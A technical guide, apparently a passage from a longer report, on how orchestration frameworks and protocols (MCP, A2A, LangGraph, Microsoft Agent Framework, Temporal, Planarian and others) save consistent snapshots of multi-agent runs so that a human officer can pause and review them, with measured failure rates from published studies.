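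For long jobs, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension lets a server answer a tool call with a task ID instead of a result. The client then checks at intervals whether the task's status is working, input required, completed, failed or cancelled. The server must durably create the task before sending the ID, and the client should store the ID so that it can keep checking after a restart. Agent 5 can therefore reconnect to its analysis if the snapshot contains the ID.

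Some uncertainty remains:

- **Availability.** The server alone decides whether a call becomes a task, and Model Context Protocol notes that support also varies between clients.
- **Lost IDs.** The server generates the ID, so if the connection breaks before the ID arrives, the client has no way to ask about the task. It can't request a list of its tasks either. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, explains that an earlier version had such a list. Once the protocol no longer kept sessions, there was no natural way to limit the list to the right client.
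- **Expiry.** The server may delete a task when its lifetime is over, which in Vaswani's example is five minutes. The orchestrator should therefore keep asking during the review, store the result and hold it back from the agents.
- **Misleading success.** A task counts as completed even if the tool returned an error, so a refused payment can appear as "completed". The reviewer has to see the result as well as the status.
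- **Cancellation.** The server must acknowledge a request to cancel but doesn't have to stop the work. A later section reports how often cancellation fails in practice.

### Tasks in A2A

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for delegating work to other agents, including those of other companies. Its version 1.0 dates to March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, closing a connection does not end a task, and a client that reconnects to an unfinished task first receives the task's current state. An orchestrator can therefore close its A2A connections during a pause without cancelling the work, which it cannot do with an ordinary MCP call.

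Here too, the server generates the task ID. Ghumare warns that a request to another agent by default returns only when the task has ended or needs input. If the connection breaks before then, the client may not have the ID. Setting the option to return immediately gives the client the ID at the start. A client that never received the ID may still find the task by listing its tasks and filtering them by conversation, status or time of last change.

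Each message also has an ID, which the receiving agent can optionally use to detect duplicates. Clix, which runs an A2A server, uses a separate idempotency key if the client supplies one and the message ID otherwise. Before repeating a request after a restart, an orchestrator needs to check whether the receiving agent detects duplicates.

A2A doesn't guarantee cancellation either. But if the task has already ended, the server returns an error, so the client at least knows there is nothing left to stop. Remote agents can also report progress to a web address the client has registered. Those reports may arrive while the local agents are stopped, and Ghumare advises clients to expect duplicates.

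### What to save and what to show

A reply that arrives during the review should not change the snapshot the officer is reading. The orchestrator can store the reply with its arrival time, show it next to the snapshot, and give it to the agent only after the officer decides. The officer then still learns, for example, that the payment has gone through.

| In-flight item | What to save | What to tell the reviewer |
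|---|---|---|
| Message between agents | Text, sender, recipient and message number | "A has sent B 3,000 euros, which B has not received yet." |
| Model request without a response | The complete input and the time of the request | "B is waiting for the model. Its next action is unknown." |
| Model response cut off half-way | The input, the fragment marked as incomplete, and any tool calls already started | "B's response broke off. A payment it requested may be under way." |
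| Tool call that only reads | The call and its identifier | "C is looking up a price. Repeating this is safe." |
| Tool call that can change something | The exact call, its identifier, any idempotency key, the time sent and the last known status | "B requested a payment of 2,500 euros at 14:02. It may or may not have gone through." |
| Remote task | The server, task ID, conversation ID if there is one, last status and expiry time | "The analysis was still running at 14:05. The result may be deleted after 15:00." |
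| Task with a cancellation request | The same, plus the time of the request and any acknowledgement | "Cancellation requested at 14:06. The task may still finish." |
| Reply received during the review | The reply and its time of arrival, separate from the snapshot | "Confirmation of the payment arrived at 14:10, after the agents had stopped." |

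## What orchestration frameworks save at an interrupt

Few developers write markers or message counters themselves. They build their agents on an orchestration framework, which determines when to save, what to include and what a review tool can display. LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework both run in supersteps, which provide most of what a consistent cut requires. Other frameworks save one agent or one workflow at a time, and the developer has to combine those saves into a consistent snapshot.

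### How a round replaces markers

LangGraph is an open-source framework from the company LangChain. It borrows its rounds from Pregel, a Google system for processing large graphs. LangChain's *Pregel* divides each superstep into three phases:

1. **Plan.** LangGraph selects the steps whose inputs changed in the previous round.
2. **Execution.** The selected steps run in parallel.
3. **Update.** LangGraph applies everything the steps have written.

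LangChain specifies that no step can see what another is writing during execution, so a message that A sends in round 5 can't reach B before round 6. This delay serves the same purpose as a marker. If the orchestrator saves between the two rounds, B's state can't include a message that A has yet to send, and all the messages from round 5 are still in the queue. The agents' states and the queue together form a consistent cut with its channel contents.

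Suppose A pays B 3,000 euros in the same round in which B refunds 500. At the end of the round, A holds 7,000, B holds 500 and the queue holds 3,500, a total of 11,000. The run was actually in this state, because no agent works between rounds, whereas the marker algorithm can record a state that the run never passed through. Rounds also make it easy to tell when a run is over. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, a run ends when every node is inactive and no messages are in transit, a condition that Chandy and Lamport needed a snapshot to detect.

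The drawback is that the officer has to wait for the slowest step. If the five agents from the section on safepoints shared a superstep, the officer would wait the full 600 seconds for agent 5's remote analysis. The developer can reduce the wait to 45 seconds by splitting the analysis into two steps, one that starts the remote job and stores its ID and a later one that checks for the result.

The wait gets longer if the developer limits how many steps run at once. In *Best Pattern for "Batch" Human Review with Multiple LangGraph Workers*, a thread on LangChain's forum, Louis reports a test in which LangGraph ran every parallel task before it surfaced any interrupt, even with such a limit. If 20 agents ran two at a time for five minutes each, and the first asked for approval after a minute, the officer would see that request 50 minutes into the run.

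### Threads and checkpoints in LangGraph

A LangGraph developer describes the work as a graph. Its nodes are functions, each of which can be a whole agent, and its edges determine which node runs next. The nodes communicate through shared values, which LangGraph calls "channels". If two nodes write to the same value in one round, a function called a reducer can combine the results, for example by appending both to a list.

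LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every superstep under a thread, an identifier for a continuing piece of work. In an example from LangChain's *Checkpointers*, a graph with two nodes in sequence produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. Each checkpoint contains the shared values, the nodes due to run next and a reference to the previous checkpoint, so a reviewer can go back through the run. Only one run at a time should use a thread. Overlapping runs can overwrite each other's writes, according to an answer in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, another forum discussion.

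A durability setting determines when the checkpoints reach storage:

- **Sync.** LangGraph writes each checkpoint before the next step starts.
- **Async.** LangGraph writes it while the next step runs, so a crash can lose it.
- **Exit.** LangGraph writes only when the run finishes, fails or reaches an interrupt.

In exit mode, the officer still gets the paused state but can't look back at the steps that led to it. If C has overwritten its price of 25 euros with 29, the old price is gone.

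Every mode leaves some state out of the checkpoint. LangChain's *Persistence* explains that LangGraph keeps long-term memory in separate stores. An agent that is itself a graph has its own checkpoints, and a review tool gets their contents only if it requests subgraphs.

### When one branch pauses and another finishes

A node pauses the run by calling the function `interrupt()` with whatever the reviewer should see, such as the text of an order. According to LangChain, the function then raises an exception that stops the node, and LangGraph catches the exception, saves the state and waits without a time limit. The reviewer's answer becomes the return value of `interrupt()`. A developer can accidentally disable the pause by wrapping the call in a general error handler, which would catch the exception before LangGraph does.

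The interrupt stops a superstep before it completes, so the latest full checkpoint dates from before that superstep. Other branches may have finished, and LangGraph stores their writes in a separate table, `checkpoint_writes`, linked to that checkpoint, so it doesn't have to rerun them after the pause.

These stored writes, also called pending writes, are much like messages in flight, because the finished branch has sent its result but it hasn't reached the shared state. The checkpoint and the stored writes together form a consistent cut, in which each finished branch has completed its step and the paused branch is at the start of its own.

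However, the paused branch may have done a lot since the node began. If B looked up three suppliers, compared their prices and drafted an order, all inside one node, the checkpoint contains none of that work. The officer sees only what B passed to `interrupt()`. In a sample program from the forum thread that Louis started, each worker writes its draft in one node and asks for a review in the next. This saves the draft in a checkpoint before the pause, so the worker doesn't have to write it again afterwards.

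### Does the displayed state include the finished branch?

Whether a reviewer sees the finished branch's writes depends on how the review tool requests the state. According to *LangGraph Checkpoint 与时间回溯*, a Chinese-language guide to LangGraph's source code, there are two cases:

- If the tool requests the latest state of a thread without naming a checkpoint, LangGraph applies the stored writes before returning the shared values.
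- If the tool names a checkpoint by its ID or lists the thread's history, LangGraph returns the shared values as they were before the round.

Suppose a run may spend 5,000 euros and keeps a shared total of the money committed so far, which starts at zero. In one superstep, C commits 3,000 euros to market reports and finishes, while B pauses for approval of its order for 2,500. The latest state shows 3,000 euros committed, so the officer can see that B's order would exceed the limit. If the tool saves the checkpoint's ID and uses it to load the same checkpoint for a second officer during the same pause, the total is zero and the order appears to be within the limit.

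*What is the situation of supersteps in a graph containing interrupted subgraph* (Chad, 2025) provides direct evidence for the second case. Chad ran a graph in which one of two parallel nodes paused, then printed the history after resuming. In the entry for the pause, the finished node's text appears only as the result of that node's task, not among the shared values. This fits LangChain's *StateSnapshot*, which defines the displayed state as the state at the beginning of a step.

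The evidence for the first case is weaker because it comes from simplified source code in a third-party guide. LangChain's own JavaScript package has an option to apply pending writes when preparing a snapshot for display, but the option's description doesn't specify when LangGraph uses it. Developers can check their own version by pausing a two-branch graph and printing the state both ways. LangGraph changes often, so a release such as LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* may not behave exactly as the guide describes.

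A review tool can avoid the problem by reading the latest state once, when the pause begins, and storing what it displays. It should also show each task's result separately, so the officer can tell what the other branches added during the unfinished round.

The two views can also differ on open requests. LangChain's *tasks_w_writes* function prepares tasks for display. Its live option limits the interrupts listed in each task to those that still need an answer; without it, the tasks also list answered ones. A tool that used the unfiltered list as a to-do list would prompt the officer to approve the same order again.

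### Several requests at once

If several branches pause in one superstep, each interrupt has its own identifier, and the program can return all the answers together, keyed by identifier. Louis wanted to merge the requests first, because several agents might be missing the same evidence. LangGraph can't run the merging code as part of the graph because the graph has stopped, so Louis built a separate service that collects the requests, merges duplicates, asks the person once and sends each agent its answer.

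Identifiers work less well when one node makes several requests. LangGraph matches answers to interrupts within a node by order, so the interrupts must occur in the same order when the node runs again. Tools that run in parallel may reach their interrupts in a different order each time. In *ToolNode doesn't collect all interrupts from parallel tool execution*, jamesheavey reports a test with LangGraph 1.0.5 in which three drawing tools in one node each requested input. All three reached their interrupts, but LangGraph recorded only the square-drawing tool's request. When the test program answered that request, the answer went to the circle-drawing tool.

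The maintainers had not confirmed this bug report, and later versions may behave differently. With payments instead of shapes, the same fault would cause the run to place a different order from the one an officer approved. Until a developer repeats the test on the current version, it seems safer to give each tool that needs approval its own node.

The review screen can also omit requests. Example code in *Interrupts and message editing*, from the documentation for the chat interface assistant-ui, loads interrupts only from the first task in the list. This works for a graph with one branch, but if the second of two branches pauses for approval, the screen won't show the request. A review tool should instead use LangGraph's single list of all pending interrupts.

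### Approval as a step in Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework also runs in supersteps, and its units of work are called executors. It saves a checkpoint after all the executors in a superstep have finished. Microsoft says the checkpoint contains the messages for the next superstep, the executors' states, the shared state, and pending requests and responses.

An approval is a separate step in the graph, called a request port, rather than a call inside another step. In Microsoft's (2026) example of an expense claim, a manager approves the claim first, then the budget and compliance departments review it in parallel, and a barrier holds back the reimbursement until both have answered.

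This design makes the saved state easier to read. The executor that prepares the request finishes its work and passes the request on as a message, so it doesn't stop halfway through a step as a LangGraph node does. The checkpoint can then include the executor's results and those of other branches that finished in the same round, without a separate table of stored writes.

Developers have to turn on some of this themselves. The basic runner keeps everything in memory, so a restart during the review would erase the run unless the program saves checkpoints to a file or database. Microsoft also offers a durable version, which saves after each step and doesn't rerun completed agents after a restart. When it runs on Microsoft's cloud service Azure Functions, a review tool can request a list of pending approvals from a status address, but only if the developer has enabled it.

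### State that the developer has to hand over

A framework can save only the state it has access to. In Microsoft's framework, an executor often keeps data in its own variables, and its developer must write one method that adds them to the checkpoint and another that restores them (`on_checkpoint_save` and `on_checkpoint_restore` in Python).

Suppose buying agent B keeps a list of orders it plans to place next. If the developer forgot to write the method that saves the list, the checkpoint contains B's messages and requests but not the list. The officer could approve one order without knowing that five more are waiting. If the developer wrote that method but forgot the one that restores the list, the officer can read the list, but B won't have it after a restart.

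A saved checkpoint may fail to load. For security, Microsoft's file and database storage loads only a set of known data types, and any other type makes the load fail. Developers should therefore test that a checkpoint loads before they rely on it for a review.

Eino, a framework for the Go language from the open-source project CloudWeGo, makes the choice explicit at each interrupt. CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework* describes three kinds:

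- A basic interrupt saves nothing about the agent's internal state.
- A stateful interrupt saves an object that the developer supplies, such as the number of items processed.
- A composite interrupt combines the requests of several subagents with the state of their parent.

Each request also has an address, such as "agent A, graph node 3, tool call 123", showing where in a nested team it came from. But the developer of a custom parent agent has to catch its subagents' interrupts and wrap them in a composite one. If the reviewer answers only one of several requests, the developer must also have the waiting agents interrupt again to preserve their state.

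In Eino's lower-level graph package, the checkpoint doesn't include the explanation shown to the reviewer. If the reviewer saw "Order 100 headsets for 2,500 euros", the saved state may not contain that sentence. An application that needs to prove later what the reviewer read has to save that text separately. It also has to provide its own checkpoint store, because the package has no default one, according to CloudWeGo's *Eino* manual.

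### Saving one agent or workflow at a time

Some frameworks don't run steps in shared rounds. LlamaIndex Workflows starts a step as soon as an event for it arrives. A program can save the workflow's context, including its shared values and queued events, as text and reload it later. OpenAI's Agents SDK stops a run when a tool call needs approval and returns a storable run state containing the conversation so far and the calls awaiting a decision. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) records a session as a list of events, which include changes to the session's stored values.

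Each of these records covers one workflow, run or session. If an orchestrator runs several at once and saves them one after another, the combined snapshot can be inconsistent, just as when it copied A and B in turn. The orchestrator therefore needs markers, a common lock or a log of the messages between the runs.

Each snapshot in Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services, covers only one agent. A program can take a snapshot at any time and choose which fields to include. According to Strands Agents' *Snapshots*, the usual selection includes the conversation, the agent's stored values, any open interrupts and data from the model provider.

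That selection includes the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) in TypeScript but not in Python. Loading a snapshot changes only the fields it contains. Suppose B's instructions set a spending limit of 2,000 euros when a Python program took the snapshot, and someone later raised the limit to 5,000. Loading the snapshot restores the old conversation but keeps the new limit, a combination that may never have existed. For a review, the program should explicitly include the system prompt.

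Strands snapshots also have a field for the application's own data. Developers could store the vector clocks described earlier in this field, which would let a review tool test whether separately saved agent states are consistent with each other. Developers would still have to save the messages in flight.

A framework can also save state before a step instead of after it. In September 2025, Pydantic's graph library recorded the state before each node ran, along with a status such as "running", "success" or "error". If a crash interrupts a node, the reviewer can see from the status that the node had started, but not how far it got.

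### Temporal: recomputing the state from a history

Temporal is a general service for programs that have to survive crashes and long waits. Developers can run an agent framework on top of it. Instead of saving the program's state, Temporal saves an event history from which the program can work out its state again. Warrick (2026), in *Durable, flexible multi-agent systems*, describes how this works:

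1. The main program, called a workflow, requests model and tool calls, and Temporal records each request and result.
2. If the machine fails, another machine runs the workflow again from its history.
3. For every call that had finished, Temporal supplies the recorded result without making the call again.
4. The workflow arrives at the point it had reached before and continues.

This works only if the workflow does the same thing each time, so its code can't read the clock or use random numbers directly. A model call that was running when the machine failed has no recorded result, so it starts over. The same applies to tool calls, so Warrick advises using idempotency keys for any call with a side effect.

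For a single workflow, any point in the history is a consistent cut, for the same reason as in an orchestrator's log. But the history is less convenient for a reviewer than a list of current values. It includes B's payment requests and the replies, but may not include B's remaining budget if the workflow calculates it. The workflow has to make such values available to the review tool. In Warrick's demonstration, the workflow stores the pending question in a variable so that a dashboard can display it.

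The demonstration is a fictional ice cream delivery service in which agents assess orders, assign drivers and sometimes ask a person to decide. Warrick stopped the machine's worker program while an agent was waiting for a person's decision. After a restart, the request was still pending and the delivery could go ahead once someone approved it. The waiting agent ran on LangGraph with checkpoints stored only in memory, so LangGraph alone would have lost the paused state.

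A workflow that never ends would build up history without limit. Warrick's driver workflows therefore start a new history once the old one passes a certain size, and carry over only selected values, such as the driver's position and number of deliveries. A reviewer who wants to know why a driver took a certain route may have to open an earlier history.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | When it saves | What it includes | What it leaves out | Does it keep messages in flight? |
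|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | After each superstep, plus each branch's writes as it finishes | Shared values, next nodes, open interrupts | A paused node's work since it started; long-term memory | Yes, including stored writes, but some views don't add these to the shared values |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | After each superstep | Executor states, shared state, open requests and responses | Executor variables without a save method | Yes, all messages for the next superstep |
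| Eino | At an interrupt | The graph's progress, the interrupt's address, any state the developer supplies | Internal state the developer doesn't supply; in the graph package, the text shown to the reviewer | CloudWeGo does not list them separately |
| Strands Agents | When the program asks | One agent's conversation, stored values and open interrupts | Other agents; in Python, the system prompt by default | No messages between agents |
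| Temporal | As each step of a workflow happens | Calls, results, people's answers and timers | Calculated values; progress inside a call | It keeps the request and repeats the call after a crash |

None of these records automatically includes the files and outside services that the agents use, which the next section covers.

### Two frameworks in one run

Large organisations may well use more than one framework, because different teams built their agents at different times. In one version of Warrick's demonstration, Google ADK agents assess an order, and a LangGraph agent then assigns the driver. Temporal runs each part as a separate workflow with its own history.

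If the LangGraph agent pauses to ask a person, its history contains the assessment it received but not how the other agents reached it. The reviewer has to open the first workflow's history to see that. The two histories are consistent in this case because the assessment finished before the second workflow started.

If both parts were still running and exchanging messages, the parent workflow would have to stop both at a safepoint or check that the positions it reads in their two histories form a consistent cut.

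## Shared memory, files and remote services

Agents can also influence each other through shared files and services, and the orchestrator's message log does not record this influence. A snapshot of the agents and their messages can therefore be wrong even if it passes every consistency test described so far.

*CoAgent* describes a case measured on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's online services. A faulty update had left several services on a bad version, and a repair agent had to find and fix them all. At the same time, a release agent had to create a trial copy of one service, geo, running the same version as the original.

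1. The repair agent listed the services and found three on the bad version.
2. At 4.5 seconds, the release agent looked up geo's version, which was still the bad one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, it created the trial copy with that version.
4. At 8.2 seconds, the repair agent fixed the three services on its list, which didn't include the copy.

Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the bad version and would have received customer traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the correct version. Forbidding agents to write to the same object wouldn't have helped, because these two wrote to different objects.

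A snapshot can account for such influence if it treats the shared store as another participant. Each call to the store is a message to it, each result is a message back, and the definition of a consistent cut applies unchanged. The model in *Safe to Resume?* takes this approach, and its "processes" include stored conversations, tools and the file system as well as agents.

### A new transcript with old files

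Suppose agent C raises the price of a headset in a shared file from 25 to 29 euros at 14:01. The orchestrator saves C's transcript (its conversation, including tool results) after every step, while a separate backup program copies the files every ten minutes. When the officer interrupts the run at 14:02, the review tool combines the latest transcript with the file copy from 14:00. The transcript shows that the price was changed to 29, but the file copy still has 25. C sent no messages to other agents in those two minutes, so the cut of messages between agents is consistent.

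The mismatch shows up once the file system counts as a participant.

| C's recorded transcript | Price in the recorded file | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| No call yet | 25 | Yes |
| Call sent, no result yet | 25 or 29 | Yes, with the call or its result in flight |
| Result received | 29 | Yes |
| Result received | 25 | No |
| No call yet | 29 | No |

Both inconsistent rows contain an orphan message. In one, the snapshot shows that C has received a confirmation before the file system has sent it. In the other, it shows that the file system has carried out a request before C has made it. The usual remedy is to copy the transcripts and files together while no tool call is running, using the lock described in the section on safepoints.

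### Three boundaries

*Safe to Resume?* sorts the 12 systems it examined by the main state that they restore:

- **Framework.** LangGraph and CrewAI, a framework in which agents have assigned roles, save the state of the run but not the agents' files.
- **Workspace.** Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, save project files in a hidden repository. They generally leave out running programs and files outside the project. Hermes also skips any file larger than 10 MB.
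- **Machine.** E2B saves a whole sandbox, including its files, memory and running programs. If the framework keeps the conversation outside the sandbox, the snapshot doesn't include it.

No boundary includes the services that other organisations run. The paper expresses the result of restoring a checkpoint as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

*X* = ( *sᵢ* for each *i* in *K*; *ρⱼ* for each *j* not in *K*; *W* at time *tᵣ* )

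*K* is the set of components inside the boundary, and *sᵢ* is the saved state of one of them. A component outside the boundary has state *ρⱼ*, which may be newer or older than the checkpoint. The outside world, *W*, is always in its state at the restore time *tᵣ*.

Suppose *K* contains only the agents' conversations, saved at 14:00, and someone restores them at 15:00. The agents continue with what they knew at 14:00, while the supplier's website shows the 15:00 price. If the price file survived, it also contains the 15:00 price, so the run combines state from two different times. If the machine restarted from a template, the file may contain last week's price, so the run may combine state from three.

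The same formula describes what an officer reads. A review tool displays saved state for everything in *K* and has to fetch the rest live, so *tᵣ* is when the officer opens the page.

### How often restored runs go wrong

The paper distinguishes five failures. None of them requires a damaged checkpoint.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | The checkpoint omits internal state that the run needs | An agent has recorded that a configuration file is valid, but a restart replaces the file with an unchecked one |
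| Inconsistent checkpoint | Saved parts come from different moments | The transcript contains passing tests, but the files date from before the bug fix |
| Outdated assumption | The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | A saved list of recipients still includes an employee who has left |
| Different replay | A repeated step has a different result | A random selection of tests caught a defect the first time and misses it the second time |
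| Unrecorded effect | The restore removes the record of something that did happen | An agent requests a new access key, goes back, and requests another, while the forgotten key stays valid |

To measure these failures, the researchers ran 347 tasks in each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. The tasks involved command-line work, databases and a simulated household. After each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own mechanism and repeated later steps where necessary. They counted a failure only if it affected something that could change the task's outcome. The table shows the share of executions with each failure.

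| | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Outdated assumption | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11% |
| Different replay | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 68% |
| Unrecorded effect | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2% |

LangGraph and CrewAI omit files from their checkpoints, so the checkpoints are incomplete but don't contradict themselves. Hermes and Cline save the files, but a restore can leave them out of step with the conversation. Cline lets the user restore either one alone, and Hermes restores the chosen files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation. This mismatch is arguably worse for a reviewer than leaving the files out, because an outdated file is harder to notice than a missing one.

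The figures can't be used to rank the systems, because each system saves at different times and the researchers chose to save E2B's sandbox after every tool call. Unrecorded effects were rare mainly because few tasks involved payments, emails or other lasting actions. The figures cover runs that return to an earlier point. A run that pauses and continues from its live state avoids most of these failures, but a review page built from the same saved parts would have the same gaps and contradictions.

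A separate test covered 96 workflows with lasting effects, such as payments and messages. The researchers caused a failure between the action and the save that recorded it. Recovery repeated or skipped an action in 90 workflows when the system acted before saving, and in 93 when it saved first. Changing the order doesn't solve the problem, so the outside service has to support recovery, for example by accepting idempotency keys.

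The saved text can also be ambiguous. The researchers found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If B's transcript contains "the current price is acceptable", the officer can't tell which price B meant. The researchers recommend saving concrete values, such as "29 euros at 14:01".

### Reading a shared store at one moment

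Many teams of agents keep data in a shared memory store, where each agent can write while others read. A review tool that reads the entries one after another can get wrong totals, just as an orchestrator can when it copies A and then B. *Atomic Snapshots of Shared Memory*, by Afek, Attiya and colleagues, solves this with a memory that a process can read all of as if in a single instant.

The basic method needs no lock. Suppose each agent has one entry for its balance:

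1. Whenever an agent writes its balance, it also raises a counter in the same entry.
2. The reader goes through all the entries twice.
3. If no counter has changed, all the balances were in memory together at the moment between the two passes.
4. If a counter has changed, the reader tries again.

The counters are necessary because a balance can change and then change back, which would make two different moments look the same.

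If agents keep writing, the reader could retry forever. To prevent this, each agent makes its own complete reading before every write and stores it with the new balance. If the reader sees the same agent write twice, it can use the reading stored with the second write. The agent made that reading after its first write, and so after the reader had started. With *n* agents, the reader finishes within *n* + 2 passes. A pass takes milliseconds and language-model agents write much less often than that, so two passes should nearly always be enough.

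A multiversion database makes a consistent snapshot easier to take. It keeps the old version of a record when someone changes it, so a reader can get every record as it was at one moment while others continue to write. The review tool should run all its queries in one transaction that keeps the same view throughout, because some databases otherwise give each query a newer view. It should then copy the results, because the database may not keep the old versions for as long as the review lasts.

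Either method gives a consistent view of the store, but that view must also match the transcripts. If each transcript includes the version number of every record the agent read or wrote, the review tool can run two checks. The recorded store must be at least as new as every version in the transcripts, and every change an agent made to the store must appear in that agent's transcript, at least as a call in flight.

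### When agents work from outdated data

A consistent view of the store doesn't show whether the agents themselves worked from one. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, treats each step of an agent as a read, a period in which the model generates its answer, and a write. The middle part can last minutes, in which other agents can change what the first one read. Khan formally defines four anomalies:

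- **Stale generation.** An agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then writes something based on the old value.
- **Phantom tool.** An agent plans to use a tool, but someone removes the tool before the agent acts.
- **Causal cascade.** The system undoes one agent's work, but another agent that relied on it carries on.
- **Reordered effects.** An agent requests several actions in one order, and they take effect in another.

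How often stale generation occurs depends mostly on the team's design. Khan tested six designs based on published examples, with 100 sessions each, using the older model GPT-4o. In the one design where a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions. It never occurred in the 500 sessions with the other designs. Khan also found no case in 600 traces from an existing collection of agent runs, but few of these had agents reading and rewriting the same data. The risk seems low for teams that coordinate only by messages.

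An outdated reading doesn't always affect what an agent produces. Khan took cases of stale generation, in all of which the agent had read an entry before anyone had filled it in, and gave the same agents the newer value instead. An agent that reviewed a document changed its verdict in all 43 cases, and an engineering agent changed its decision in 18 of 33. An agent that wrote text changed nothing in any of 100 cases. In a controlled test with an old value and a new one, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. An officer who relies on another agent's assessment should therefore check which version that agent assessed.

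Shared memory can also lose work. In Letta, a platform where several agents can share a block of memory, Khan had four agents add steps to a common plan in each of six rounds. The agents overwrote each other's steps, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error message. Even a perfect snapshot of the block would show only the six remaining steps. The officer could find the missing ones only by comparing the block with the agents' transcripts.

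Transcripts can also show tool calls in a different order from the one in which they took effect. When a model requests several calls in one response, LangGraph's standard tool component runs them at the same time but lists the results in the order of the requests. Khan gave three models a five-step task, from creating a database to switching on live traffic. In 24 of the 33 responses that contained several calls, the effects occurred in the wrong order, but all 33 transcripts showed the requested order. The tool delays were simulated, so the rate may differ in practice. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem, but a snapshot should still include the time each call finished.

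One way to prevent stale generation is to check, before an agent's step takes effect, whether anything the agent read has changed, and to restart the step if so. In most of Khan's comparisons, this added no measurable token use, and in one it added about 8 percent. Each repeated step adds roughly one model response, so token use rises with the number of conflicts. Locking the data in advance used up to 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o, and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The check must cover steps that only read, since their results can influence other agents. A version that skipped those steps still allowed stale generation in 3 percent of sessions in one workload.

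### CoAgent: telling agents what has changed

Repeating steps gets expensive when agents conflict all the time or when one task takes hours. *CoAgent* relies instead on the ability of a language model to judge whether a change affects its plan:

1. The system puts the agents in a fixed order at the start. The final result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, it gets the changes made so far by agents before it in the order, and none made by agents after it.
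3. Changes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent changes an object after a later agent has already done so, the system undoes the later agent's change and restores the right order where necessary.
4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has read, the later agent gets a notification. It decides whether its plan is affected and repairs only the affected parts.

Notifications go only from earlier to later agents. If they went both ways, two agents could keep correcting their work in response to each other and never finish.

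Before making a change, every tool has to save what it needs to undo that change. Some actions, such as payments and external emails, can't be undone, so the system holds them back until all earlier agents have finished.

In the cluster example, the release agent learned that geo's version had changed and corrected its copy with one command. The whole run took 32.8 seconds. Running the two agents in sequence took 50.2 seconds, using locks took 53.1 seconds, and doing a full restart after the conflict took 63.7 seconds.

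The researchers built ten pairs of tasks that were bound to conflict and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, only 13 percent of runs had a correct result. CoAgent was within 5 percent of the accuracy of running the tasks in sequence and 1.4 times as fast, but used 1.15 times as many tokens. Locks gave almost no speed advantage, because the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average. Restarting after a conflict was slower than working in sequence and used 1.83 times as many tokens. This is much more than in Khan's comparisons, but these tasks were chosen for their conflicts.

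CoAgent's remaining errors occurred in 5 of 100 runs, when an agent received a notification and misjudged whether it mattered. The agents ran on a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and the researchers expect stronger models to do better.

CoAgent guarantees the correct final state only once all agents have finished and no notifications are outstanding. A snapshot taken earlier can include changes that the system is about to undo, so it should also include undelivered notifications as messages in flight. An officer who interrupts the run just after the repair would then see both the bad copy and the notification that should lead the release agent to correct it.

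### Planarian: local files and remote calls together

Guo and colleagues address consistency between an agent's own files and a remote service. In their example, an agent cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If someone restores only the report to an earlier version, it no longer matches the database.

Their system, Planarian, runs the agent's local tools in a sandbox and sends its remote calls through a proxy, which logs them in order. It takes a snapshot between tool calls:

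1. **Wait.** It waits for the exclusive lock from the section on safepoints, so that no tool call is running.
2. **Freeze the sandbox.** This also stops background programs, which could otherwise keep changing files between tool calls.
3. **Save the processes.** It normally stores only the memory that has changed since the previous snapshot.
4. **Save the files.** The file system marks the current version and copies no data at this point.
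5. **Record the position in the log of remote calls,** for example "after call 41".
6. **Commit.** The snapshot becomes valid only if every part has succeeded.
7. **Unfreeze.** The programs continue and new tool calls can start.

No call is running when Planarian records the position, so the saved files and the position belong to the same moment.

To return to this snapshot, Planarian has to undo call 42 and everything after it, in reverse order. Whenever the agent changes the database, the proxy copies the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. This lets the proxy restore rows that the agent changed or deleted and remove rows that the agent added. It rejects any call that it can't undo. The prototype can undo changes only in SQL databases. A later section discusses when to undo actions after a rejection.

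The snapshot contains a position in the log but no copy of the remote data, so an officer can't read the database from the snapshot alone. While the agents are stopped, the live database should still be in the recorded state, and the review tool can read it directly. Once the agents resume, the tool would have to reconstruct the old contents from the rows that the proxy saved.

All of this assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. Suppose C raises a price from 25 to 29 in call 42, and an employee then corrects it to 31. Undoing call 42 restores 25 and erases the correction. If the employee changes the price during the review, the officer reads a database that no longer matches position 41. The same problem arises when agents in separate sandboxes share a database. They would need a common proxy and lock, which the design that Guo and colleagues tested does not include.

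The overhead is small. Guo and colleagues recorded agents' tool calls and replayed them with a snapshot after each call.

| Tasks | Planarian | Full copy each time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% longer | 20% longer |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | under 3% longer | 59% longer |
| 50 tasks with a remote database | 3% longer | not tested |

Most snapshots finish while the agent is waiting for its model to respond. Remote calls took 1.3 times as long because of the extra database statements, but this added less than 0.3 percent to the total time.

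### Services that offer no snapshot

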